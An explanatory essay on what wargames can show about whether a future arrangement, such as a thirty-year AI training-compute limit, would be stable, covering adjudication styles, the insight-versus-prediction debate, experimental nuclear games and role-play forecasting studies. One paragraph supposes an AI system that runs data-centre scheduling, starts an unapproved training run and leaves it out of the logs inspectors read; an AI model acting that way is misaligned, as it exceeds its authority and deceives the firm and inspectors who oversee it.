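# What wargames can and cannot show about whether a future would be stable

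## What is a wargame, and what would it test about a future?

A wargame is an exercise in which people (or, lately, computer programs) play opposing actors and make decisions that change what happens next. The modern form began in Prussia. In 1811 Leopold von Reisswitz, a civil servant, built a table with three-dimensional terrain and pieces in regimental colours, according to the German armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook*. He and his son developed it into a game, which the chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced to the army after seeing a demonstration in 1824. Other nations soon copied the technique, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), and businesses, emergency services, universities and humanitarian organisations now use it too.

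People who write about the world after advanced AI have also taken up wargaming. They describe a future in which certain rules or bargains keep the peace, assign its main roles to players, and watch whether anyone breaks the arrangement. The depicted future is the world that such a scenario describes, including its rules and bargains.

Suppose two rival states and the three firms that build the most capable AI systems agree to limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to build an AI system, for thirty years. Inspectors visit data centres to check that everyone complies. The scenario's author believes the agreement would hold.

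The Bundeswehr defines a model as a simplified representation of something, a simulation as a model run over time, a simulation game as a simulation with at least two parties that behave as humans do, and a wargame as a simulation game about a conflict. By these definitions, an essay about the compute limit is at best a model, and a spreadsheet that projects chip production and inspection costs over thirty years is a simulation. A wargame begins when someone plays the head of one of the firms, has something to gain from cheating, and faces a rival.

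### From scenario to debrief

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials of a wargame: players make decisions, something opposes them, and they have to deal with the consequences. Its definition requires human players and classes contests between automated players as simulation. Researchers now also use language models as players, so a wider definition that includes automated players is more useful.

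A wargame starts with a sponsor's problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises designers not to proceed until the sponsor can state the problem, and then to limit the game to three or four objectives. The designers write a scenario that sets the date, the place, the events that led up to the present, and what each player controls. For the compute limit, they might open in the ninth year, with one state's economy stalling and an unexplained power line on a satellite photograph. They also give each team goals, since players who do not know what they want cannot choose sensibly. A firm's team might have to stay solvent and keep its best engineers. If its only goal were to comply with the agreement, the outcome would be decided before play began.

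Sabin (2021), an emeritus professor at King's College London, points out in the lecture *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* that most strategic games have room for teams representing only a few prominent states or blocs, so the organisers have to manage the rest. In the compute game, the organisers would probably have to play chip manufacturers, voters and every country outside the agreement, even though a firm that wants to cheat needs at least one of those countries to take it in.

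Play then proceeds in turns. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), written from inside the US Naval War College's wargaming department, describes the usual pattern there. Opposing teams each choose a course of action and write orders at the same time. A group of specialists then works out what happened, using the best available data, their own judgement and sometimes dice. This is called adjudication, and the person or team that does it is the umpire. The umpire reports the result to the players, who start the next turn from there. Often each side sees only part of what is happening. In the Royal Navy's convoy games of the Second World War, players commanding escort ships looked at the board through a restrictive screen and could not see the submarines' tracks.

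The length of a turn affects what a wargame can show. A turn can take minutes or days of the players' time and represent hours or years in the story. A one-day game with six turns would have to move the compute agreement forward five years per turn. A state could then decide to build a secret data centre, finish it, train a system in it and face discovery within a single turn, and the game would leave out the doubts and changes of government that might have stopped the project along the way.

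The game ends with a debrief. NATO's planners call the group discussion a hot-wash and also recommend a written survey, because forceful talkers and, in multinational teams, native speakers tend to dominate the discussion. Analysts compare the answers with their notes on what the teams said while deciding. Much of the evidence about stability comes from this stage. Suppose a state's team keeps to the compute limit for all six turns. It may have considered building a secret data centre and judged that the inspectors would find it, or it may never have thought of one. The team's moves would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would it have considered whether the agreement could be evaded.

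### Who decides what follows from a move

Wargames differ most in how the umpire reaches a decision. Suppose one team says it is building the secret data centre, and the umpire must decide whether the other state finds out.

In a rigid game, rules written beforehand determine what happens. For example, a table might give the inspectors a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, and the umpire rolls dice to see whether they succeed. Anyone can read and criticise the rules, which stay the same from one session to the next. The original Prussian wargames were rigid. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, the procedures grew tedious, and many players began to exploit the rules to win instead of studying military problems.

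The free game developed in reaction to the rigid game. In an 1876 book, Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois argued that umpires should set aside the charts and tables and decide outcomes from their own expertise. In a free version of the compute game, a former arms inspector might listen to how the team plans to hide the building's power supply and rule that the plan would work for about three years. Such an umpire can handle tricks that the rule-writers didn't foresee. A semi-rigid game falls between the two, with rules that produce a result the umpire may change or overrule.

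In other formats, the players do part of the umpire's job. In a matrix game, the team that wants to hide the data centre must give specific reasons why it would succeed, the other teams argue against them, and a short discussion leads directly to an outcome. A tabletop exercise is an even looser, discussion-based wargame, with roles and a scenario but usually few formal rules. *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes a facilitator introducing problems one at a time, perhaps as a written message or a simulated telephone call, while the players talk through each one using their existing plans and procedures as a guide.

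Not everyone would count the tabletop exercise as a wargame. Emergency agencies list games separately from tabletop exercises and describe them as having two or more teams that usually compete. Sabin requires opposed roles with conflicting aims, and unscripted rounds in which the players must deal with the results of earlier choices. He complains that many so-called wargames are only large unstructured discussions. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly distinguishes a seminar game, where an argument among experts still leads to decisions with consequences, from a structured conversation about a scenario.

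This distinction affects what we could learn from an exercise on the compute limit. Suppose the facilitator announces that inspectors have found an illegal data centre and asks each team how it would respond. That is a reasonable way to study how the parties would handle a breach, but it cannot show whether any of them would commit one, because no player has had to make that choice. Testing that requires a player who has the option of cheating and a reason to do it, and another who is trying to catch them.

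Rigid rules work best where the important facts are physical. The convoy games could rely on the known speed, turning circle and visibility of ships and submarines, which left the players free to experiment with tactics. No comparable measurements exist for how well inspectors would find hidden computing a decade or two from now. In a rigid game the 20 per cent chance of discovery is the designer's guess, and in a free game the umpire makes a similar guess without stating it. Either way, the guess partly determines whether cheating is worthwhile.

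### Games for teaching and games for answering a question

The purpose of a wargame can be to give its players experience or to give other people information. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls the first kind a learning game and the second an analytic game, and the two can look identical to an observer. Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Naval War College's standard text in the 1960s, thought that most games do a little of both but that designers do better to choose one as the main purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats this advice.

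The choice between teaching and analysis would shape the design of a game about the compute limit. A teaching version might prepare officials for disputes over inspections. Its designers could properly script a violation, since the trainees need one to practise on, and the game succeeds if the officials understand the procedure afterwards. An analytic version would test whether a violation occurs at all, so scripting one would ruin it. Its designers also need to plan in advance which decisions to record and how, and to have analysts sit with the teams and take down their reasoning. NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests at least one or two analysts for each team. A report that "the agreement collapsed in year twelve" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of game it was.

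Even analytic wargames usually belong near the start of an inquiry. NATO's wargamers use them to generate ideas that other methods then check, and do not regard a game by itself as a validation tool. FEMA does describe games as useful for validating plans and procedures. The two positions can be reconciled, because a team can carry out an emergency plan in an afternoon to see where it fails, but cannot test a thirty-year agreement among rivals that way.

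### Defection and strategic stability

An actor defects when it breaks the rule or bargain that a depicted future depends on. Strategic stability is the condition in which no actor sees enough gain in attacking, racing or defecting to do it. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes a balance that gives neither side good reason to strike first or to build up its arsenal. Sabin notes that games at King's College London set out to study how new missile defences would affect that balance. Under the compute limit, strategic stability means that all the parties keep finding compliance the better choice.

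A small piece of arithmetic makes the condition more exact. Let *G* be what an actor expects to gain by breaking the limit without discovery, *L* what it expects to lose if the others catch it, and *q* the chance, in its own estimate, that they will. Measure both *G* and *L* against what it would have had by complying. Breaking the limit looks worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, or equivalently *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

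An actor that expects to gain twice as much as it stands to lose will be tempted unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. Good inspection raises *q*, and credible punishment raises *L*. All three quantities are the actor's own estimates, so an agreement with excellent inspectors can still fail if one government wrongly believes they are incompetent.

If one state comes to believe that its rival is already training a forbidden system, it can no longer count on compliance to keep it safe, and cheating becomes more attractive. A false rumour could lead a government to break an agreement it wanted to keep. Whether the limit is stable therefore depends on what each party believes about the others as well as on the agreement's penalties.

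Each kind of actor has its own ways of defecting. A state can build a secret data centre, perhaps inside a military site that inspectors have no right to enter. It can buy the chips through intermediaries in third countries and use its intelligence service to help hide the project. It could also break the limit openly, by expelling the inspectors and accusing the other side of cheating first.

A firm has no territory of its own to hide in, but it could move its engineers and training runs to a country outside the agreement whose government would welcome the investment. It would gain a lead over its two competitors but might lose its customers at home. A more cautious firm might stay and divide one large training run into several that each fall under the limit, and lawyers would then argue about whether that complies with the agreement.

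An AI system would not sign the agreement, but it could break the limit by acting against its instructions. Suppose a firm uses one to schedule work in its data centres and write the logs that inspectors read. The system might start a training run that nobody approved and leave it out of the logs. The firm would then be in breach without knowing it, and so perhaps would the state that vouched for the firm. The arithmetic above is also least reliable for AI systems. Players can draw on history and experience to guess what a government or company would count as a gain or loss. It is much less certain what, if anything, a future AI system would count as either, so the person playing it has to make something up.

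### The claim, and why nobody can look up the answer

Calling the compute limit stable for thirty years means claiming that nobody in any of these roles would find breaking it worthwhile at any point in that time. This is much stronger than claiming that most parties would usually comply. Even without the AI systems, the two states and three firms make 150 actor-years over the period. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting each year, the chance of no defection in thirty years would be about 22 per cent. A game tests the claim in particular cases, by showing whether a player with a given role and given information sees a way to gain by cheating and takes it.

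Researchers cannot study how real states and firms have behaved under such a limit instead of running a wargame, because no limit on training compute has lasted thirty years. AI training on a scale worth limiting is much younger than that. Older arms-control treaties offer partial parallels, but their inspectors counted things like missiles, which could not falsify the count as an AI system might. Waiting for a real example would produce only one case, too late to guide the decision to sign. Even thirty years without a known breach would be ambiguous, because a secret data centre could have gone undetected.

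Players in the wartime convoy games worked out that submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships to attack, and the war at sea soon showed that they were right. Games about distant futures can't be checked this way. Compton and colleagues call the data on future warfare incomplete and speculative, and the Bundeswehr warns that conclusions become less valid the further into the future a game is set.

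The German planners nevertheless hold that repeated play can supply data on rare and poorly documented hypothetical situations. In one sense it certainly can, since running the compute game twenty times would produce twenty records of what players did when given a description of the agreement and a role in it. It is less clear whether those records are also evidence about real governments, firms and AI systems in the 2040s. That question is central to the professional dispute over whether wargames predict or only give insight.

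## Can a wargame predict, or does it only give insight?

Most professional wargamers would say that games give insight but do not predict. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls this the widely accepted view and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. More recently, political scientists have begun to use games as experiments. They run the same game many times, change one feature, and count what the players do.

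Suppose, in a game about the compute limit, a team playing one of the firms moves its engineers to a country outside the agreement and trains a forbidden system there. The organisers might conclude that a firm could do this, that a real firm probably would, or that some feature of the agreement made players more likely to try it. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

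### Insight without prediction

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that people build simplified models of the world to solve problems, and that a model is valid if it matches the world well enough to help. A commander with valid knowledge of a conflict can see which decisions are likely to work, and "to that extent" the knowledge is predictive. But a sound decision can still fail, because war also depends on thousands of small accidents that no commander controls. Rubel concludes that a game can never be truly predictive. At best, the knowledge it produces is "indicative", meaning that it suggests possibilities and some links between causes and effects.

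He takes much of the argument from John Hanley, whose 1991 dissertation *On Wargaming* ranked problems by how much we do not know about them. At one end we know every element and can calculate the answer, as an engineer can calculate how much electricity a data centre will draw. With statistical indeterminacy, we know only how the starting conditions are distributed. Inspectors might not know which port a smuggled shipment of chips has reached, but know from past seizures how often smugglers use each one. With stochastic indeterminacy, we know the starting conditions, but chance affects what our action does, as when an inspection has a known probability of finding hidden machines. With strategic indeterminacy, the outcome depends on opponents' independent choices, as when a government decides where to hide the machines and inspectors decide where to look. With structural indeterminacy, at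 the other end, we know too little about important parts of the problem to state it in any of the other forms.

The compute limit has a lot of structural indeterminacy, since nobody knows which countries will matter in the 2040s, whether a new training method will make the limit pointless, or what the leaders of the time will care about. Hanley calls a wargame a weakly structured tool suited to weakly structured problems. Rubel infers that the knowledge it produces is weakly structured too, so someone always has to judge whether it applies. He adds that only gaming will illuminate certain problems. Hanley's ranking explains why the methods of bridge engineers and pollsters would fail here, but it does not show that games succeed, since we may understand a problem too poorly for any method to work.

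A wargame can give at least three kinds of insight, none of which includes a probability. It can reveal a possible path, as when the firm's team gets around the limit in a way the agreement's drafters had not considered. One game is enough to establish that such a path exists, provided someone then checks that the steps would work outside the game. A game can also reveal a neglected motive. For example, a government's team might cheat without much wanting a more capable AI system, because its leaders fear that voters would blame them if the rival cheated first. Finally, a game can suggest a hypothesis, such as that governments cheat more readily when the economy stalls, which the organisers can compare with the history of other treaties.

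A wargame can be useful even if it only shows that something could happen. Rubel describes a game that the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, since their plan relied on surprise and they had no time to write another. American carriers did ambush them. Nobody at the game could have known this would happen, but the planners could still have sent more search aircraft to the sector the attack came from.

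Because the insight lies in the reasons for a move, Rubel advises analysts to treat a game as artificial military history, by establishing what happened, tracing it back to the decisions of players and umpires, and then judging those decisions. He is wary of relying on outcomes alone because they can come from luck. In a board game at the college, a small fleet crippled a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, a run with odds of about three in ten thousand. He is also wary of adding up results across games. Umpires might sink the same type of ship in one game because they had carefully assessed its defences and in another because they wanted damage reports for a command post to handle, so an analyst could learn nothing about the ship from the total losses.

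Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that a game's value comes from its effect on the people who play it. Unlike a reader of a novel, who only watches events, a player has to act inside the story, explain each decision to other people and live with the result for the rest of the game. They call this a "story-living" experience and say it affects people in much the way that real events do. They admit that their laboratory evidence is thin. In one experiment, students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election. Their practical claim, which does not depend on this evidence, is that a leader who has been through a crisis in a game should cope better with a real one, even if the details differ. They therefore want designers to stop ranking events by probability and to put players through events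 with serious consequences.

This kind of benefit is hard to pass on. A minister who plays the compute game may learn what it is like to suspect a rival without proof, while someone who reads the report learns only that a team cheated in year twelve.

By Perla and McGrady's own account, wargames have a mixed record of preparing people for real events. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, but say that a game FEMA ran in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina. A vivid game can also teach the wrong thing. In June 2001, the former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, a two-day game about a smallpox attack in which the epidemic ran out of control. He later told Congress that the game had convinced him that public health was a national security issue and that the country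 was unprepared. The designers had assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady say was wrong. Nunn may have been right that the country was unprepared, but the players' desperation came partly from that assumption, and playing the game could not show whether it was true.

Even if a wargame is meant to give only insight, a false insight can mislead a government as badly as a false forecast. It is also harder to catch, because nobody has named an event that should or should not occur.

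### Can advice avoid being a forecast?

Some practitioners say that wargames predict. *Just What are Wargames Good For?* (2010), a blog post, recounts a war college roundtable where a distinguished wargamer, unnamed in the post, called wargames good predictive tools. The remark was controversial, and the blogger rejects it, arguing that predicting an adversary would require far more data about its culture and motives than anyone can collect. Even a perfect copy of the world would not be enough, the blogger argues, because people are creative and do things they have never done before. The blogger also cites the ludic fallacy, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term in *The Black Swan* for treating real life as if it had the fixed and visible odds of a casino.

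These objections work against precise forecasts, such as that a particular state will break the compute limit in year twelve, but are weaker against loose ones. People have free will, yet we can still forecast that most drivers will stop at a red light. The blogger ends with a loose forecast, suggesting that a side may best predict what its enemy will do by understanding its own weak points, and that wargames can help it do so.

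Rubel's later War on the Rocks essay, *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone*, also comes close to saying that games can forecast. Gray-zone operations are hostile acts that stay below the threshold of armed conflict, such as Russia's use of "little green men" to seize Crimea or China's construction of artificial islands in the South China Sea. Rubel argues that American military games had contained warnings of them since at least the 1980s. After the Cold War, games typically set the United States against a much weaker country, whose players avoided American conventional forces and relied on political operations and special forces. Umpires usually did not let these moves have their intended effects, because the games were set up to study conventional battles. Rubel repeats that games cannot forecast "in any rigorous sense", but he thinks the United States might have countered gray-zone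 operations more effectively if it had noticed the pattern.

A warning is useful only if it makes someone think an event is more likely than before, so Rubel's pattern amounts to a forecast, though a vague one with no date. The pattern is weak evidence that games forecast well. Rubel says he grasped its significance only recently, after watching it recur over many years of games, and he does not say how many other recurring patterns matched nothing in the world. A fair test would be to write down all the patterns beforehand and then see which came true.

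The navy's games between the world wars do better on this test. They repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the way, in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands, while many officers still favoured a direct thrust from Hawaii. The navy took bases in the Marshalls and Marianas in 1944. The claim came before the campaign and concerned distances and supplies, which players could calculate, as in the convoy games. But the match is not fully independent evidence, because officers who had learned from these games planned and fought the campaign.

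Could an adviser stay out of the dispute by offering insight alone? Suppose that, after the game about the compute limit, an adviser recommends a programme to track chip exports to countries outside the agreement. Let *C* be the cost of the programme, *H* the harm if a firm trains a forbidden system abroad, *r* the share of such attempts that the programme would stop, and *p* the chance that a firm makes one. The programme is worth its cost only if

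*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

If a tracking programme costs 1 billion dollars and would stop half of all attempts at a breach, and a breach would do 100 billion dollars of harm, then the programme is worth its cost only if the chance of an attempt exceeds 2 per cent. An adviser who recommends the programme on these grounds is assuming that the chance is that high, whether or not the report gives a number.

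Defenders of insight can reasonably reply that the game supplied only the route, and that the adviser took the probability from somewhere else, perhaps from the history of smuggling. Rubel similarly writes that people must combine knowledge from games with judgement before it has useful predictive value. The reply holds as long as the adviser does consult another source. An adviser who thinks the route likely only because a team took it is using the game as a forecast. The case for games as preparation also includes a prediction that people who have played will make better decisions afterwards.

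### Games as experiments

Researchers in the experimental school ask the narrower question of whether changing one feature of a game changes its results. They write versions of the game that differ only in that feature, assign players to the versions at random, and run each version enough times to compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the changed feature is probably the cause.

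*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this method to study how cyber weapons might affect a nuclear crisis. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, who played online and at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team played the cabinet of Our State, a fictional nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour, Other State, had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, Other State invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. For each scenario, teams wrote a response plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions.

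The teams differed only in two handouts. One told them whether they had a cyber weapon that could cut off Other State's ability to launch its nuclear forces. The other told them whether Other State had such a weapon against them. This produced four groups, which differed in how often they put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario and how often they used nuclear weapons in the second:

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
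|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Has the cyber weapon and is vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerable teams mostly said that the threat made them more careful, whereas many strategists had expected a state that feared losing control of its nuclear forces to be tempted to strike first. Some vulnerable teams, however, planned to let lower commanders launch or to automate launch, which raises the risk of an accident. Teams with the cyber weapon tended to trust it. In the second scenario more than 80 per cent of them used it, most often as part of an effort to disable Other State's nuclear forces. A little over 30 per cent of teams without such a weapon still included one in their plans.

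Only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The broader finding, that possession of the weapon went with more alerts and more aggressive plans, is more secure.

For *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) ran many more games, 425 in all, by putting a game called SIGNAL online. It is a rigid game, run without an umpire, in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete over five rounds to build towns, collect resources and hold territory. In 209 games the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216 they also had low-yield precision weapons and weapons that damage infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether smaller weapons like these make nuclear war more likely, because leaders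 would find them easier to use, or less likely, because they make threats more credible.

In SIGNAL, the odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with the extra weapons, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of more than half, so the result does not establish that the weapons have no effect. Players also knew that nobody could retaliate after the fifth round. When Reddie and Goldblum removed the final round from the data, the increase grew to 24 per cent, though still not statistically significant.

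They also presented similar crises to 208 people in a written survey. Here the extra weapons raised the share of respondents who recommended a nuclear option at some point from about 33 to about 64 per cent.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran a smaller-scale comparison with national security practitioners. Every group had to write a response to the shooting down of a US military aircraft. Some groups, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft had a crew, and the others learned that it was a drone. Lin-Greenberg expected the loss of a drone to provoke less retaliation, because it creates less need to weaken the attacker and less anger. The groups' discussions supported this, and so did a survey experiment with military officers. He used the games mainly to study the reasons players gave, so his study is closer to Rubel's way of reading a game than the other two are.

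Researchers seldom have a real event to compare with their games, but Lin-Greenberg has two. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. He opens his paper with these incidents, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it, but they do suggest that the effect in his games is not just a product of the games.

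### From the game to the world

A controlled comparison with random assignment shows that a change in the game caused a change in what the players did (internal validity), but it doesn't show whether the same change would affect real leaders in the same way (external validity).

The experimental school has a good argument for trusting comparisons more than totals. Suppose that in the compute game 50 per cent of governments' teams cheat when inspectors announce their visits, and 20 per cent cheat when they arrive without notice. Players are not governments, so both figures will be off. Call the figures from the game *g*₁ and *g*₂, the true rates for real governments *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, so that *g*₁ = *w*₁ + *e*₁ and *g*₂ = *w*₂ + *e*₂. Then

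*g*₁ − *g*₂ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

If players cheat 10 points more often than governments in both versions, the errors cancel. The real rates would be 40 and 10 per cent, and surprise visits would cut cheating by 30 points, as in the game. But the errors may differ between the versions. Real governments might rarely cheat even when inspection is weak, because they move slowly or fear that their own staff would reveal it, while players cheat when they see an easy chance. The real rates might then be 15 and 12 per cent, and surprise visits would make almost no difference. The game alone can't show which case is true.

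How often players use nuclear weapons in a wargame depends on its rules, so that rate cannot be taken as the chance of nuclear war in a crisis. Reddie and Goldblum's published figures imply that a player used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of the SIGNAL games without the extra weapons. In the game that Schneider and colleagues ran, no team did so in the first scenario and 9 per cent did in the second. In SIGNAL, two nuclear players have several rounds in which to use their weapons and are rewarded with points, while each team in the other game acts as a cabinet and makes a single decision.

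Comparisons can change with the method too. The same researchers studied the same weapons in a game and in a survey, and found a large effect only in the survey. There have been no real nuclear crises of this type, so nobody can say which method gave the better answer. One reason to prefer the game is that players have to face opponents and can suffer retaliation. People also seem to pay more attention in a game, although that does not make them behave like presidents. When Schneider and colleagues compared one of their online sessions with an identical survey, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of the survey respondents.

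Researchers also give up realism to gain control. Schneider and colleagues wanted every team to face exactly the same situation, so they had no umpire and no opposing team. Each team handed in a plan, and nobody responded to it. By NATO's list of essentials this was barely a wargame, since the players did not have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. The researchers reply that many teams were thinking ahead, because they wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we do that") and saved their cyber weapon for later. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one is likely to be, so that if it had no effect in the game, they could conclude that a weaker one would have none either. But it did have an effect, so it is less clear what a weaker, more realistic weapon would have done.

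Rubel suggests a useful way to separate game results that carry over to the real world from those that do not. He thinks most games cannot be experiments, partly because organisers usually run them once, but he makes an exception for games about command and control. If players sit in separate rooms and pass orders over a network, they are really passing orders even though the war is imaginary, and researchers can measure the delays and mistakes like any other data. His gray-zone essay gives another example, a series of deterrence games in which senior officials who knew each other professionally still misread the opposing team's signals. Their misunderstanding was real even though the crisis was fictional. A decision to launch a missile in a game is different, because nobody launches a missile.

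Some questions about the compute limit are of the first sort, such as whether inspectors would find a forbidden training run. Organisers can hide one in realistic data-centre logs and give the logs to working inspectors, who will actually find it or miss it. Whether a government would order the run is a question of the second sort.

### What each view permits about the compute limit

In the example of the firm that moved its engineers abroad, someone who holds that games only give insight could conclude that the agreement has a gap and ask lawyers and customs officials whether a firm could really use it. This person could not say how likely a firm is to try. If no team had broken the limit, they could conclude only that these players found no way to break it that they thought worth taking, and would have to leave open whether others would find one.

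An experimenter who ran the game with both announced and unannounced inspections could say that surprise visits made these players less likely to cheat. If players differ from governments by about the same amount in both versions, the experimenter could also recommend surprise visits to the agreement's authors. That assumption would need support from outside the game, perhaps from older treaties that used both kinds of visit. Even then, the experimenter could not use the 20 per cent of teams that cheated to estimate the chance that the limit would fail.

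Someone could conclude from a wargame that the limit would probably last thirty years, or that it would not, only if they believed that wargames can forecast. They would first have to show that people playing roles have predicted the later actions of real governments and firms more often than informed guesses have.

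## How often have role-plays matched what people then did?

The most direct measurements come from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They described real disputes to volunteers, had groups act out the parties, and counted how often a group reached the same decision as the real parties. Across eight disputes, the groups were right 62 per cent of the time on average. People who read the same descriptions and chose the most likely outcome were right about half as often.

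### Acting out a dispute

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes the role-play procedure. The organiser writes a short account of a dispute, usually changes the names, and lists the decisions that the parties might reach. Each volunteer receives one role and reads it before reading about the dispute, because a role affects how people interpret the facts. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, cites an experiment on a law case in which pairs who read their roles before the case reached different outcomes from pairs who read them after it.

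One dispute was a strike by nurses angry that management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Each group of five played two managers, two union negotiators and a government mediator. They arranged their own meetings and improvised. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, to mimic a new employment law. At the end, each player chose from a list the decision that matched what the group had agreed, or would probably have agreed with more time. In 18 of the 22 groups, the chosen decision was the real settlement.

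Most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes. Green gave the same material to other students, who read all the roles and picked the most likely decision without acting anything out. He also emailed 558 game theorists, who use mathematics to study how rational opponents choose, and 21 sent predictions. Those 21 spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each dispute.

Over five disputes, the role-players were right 61 per cent of the time, the game theorists 28 per cent and the other students 27 per cent. Someone picking from the lists at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. These figures, from Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), leave out a sixth dispute, about a drug company's board and one of its products. Armstrong excluded it because nobody played the consumers or the regulator, so the opposing sides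 never met. The exclusion is reasonable, since he had argued earlier that role-play suits disputes in which the parties interact. But the excluded dispute was the only one in which game theorists did better than role-players, by 84 to 76 per cent. With all six included, the averages are 64 per cent for role-players, 37 for game theorists and 28 for students.

Some commentators replied that game theory might suit certain kinds of dispute better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on the new disputes, but the role-players averaged 63. The combined results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

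| Dispute | Parties | Random choice | Students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Dutch artists' union and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | American football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | Two US telecoms companies | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
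| Zenith Investment | Managers in one steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance | An employee and her employer | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | Nurses and their management | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists on all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. Running each dispute many times and choosing the most common result would have given the right answer for seven of the eight, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

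### Why acting helps

Armstrong's explanation is that each side's next step in a dispute depends on the other's last one, and an onlooker finds it hard to work through this chain of reactions in their head. Players in a role-play produce the chain by reacting to each other.

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to predict the outcomes of nine disputes by imagining themselves in each party's position, without acting anything out. The participants were 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random choice. Groups who acted out the same disputes were right 60 per cent of the time. An author who checks a depicted future by imagining how each government and firm would respond is doing something close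 to role thinking, and these results give little reason to trust that method.

Experts who know similar past disputes well can forecast about as accurately as role-play. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts listed past disputes that resembled the one being forecast and rated how similar they were, and an organiser derived a forecast from how those disputes had ended. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for experts' unaided opinions. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. For the compute limit, the equivalent would be a former arms inspector comparing it with treaties he had worked on. That would cost less than a wargame, but it would be useful only if the old treaties resembled the new one closely enough.

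### What the disputes say about firms and states

The main parties to the compute agreement are two states and three firms, so it matters which of the eight disputes resemble it. Three are about pay and conditions, three are commercial, one is between a union and a government over support for artists, and only one, the Water Dispute, is between states.

By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq, which depended almost entirely on the river for its water. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union and were massing troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Participants had to say whether Iraq would declare war, whether it would bomb the dam, or whether Syria would release more water. In reality Syria released more water, and nine of the ten role-playing groups reached the same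 outcome.

Six of the eight game theorists also got it right, and the difference between nine out of ten and six out of eight could easily be chance. The dispute also ended peacefully. If students playing dictators tend to settle whatever the circumstances, they would have been right here, but the same tendency would make them wrong about a crisis that ended in war. One peaceful case can't rule this out. The results on labour disputes are some reassurance, since six of the ten groups playing the football dispute ended in a long strike, as the real one did.

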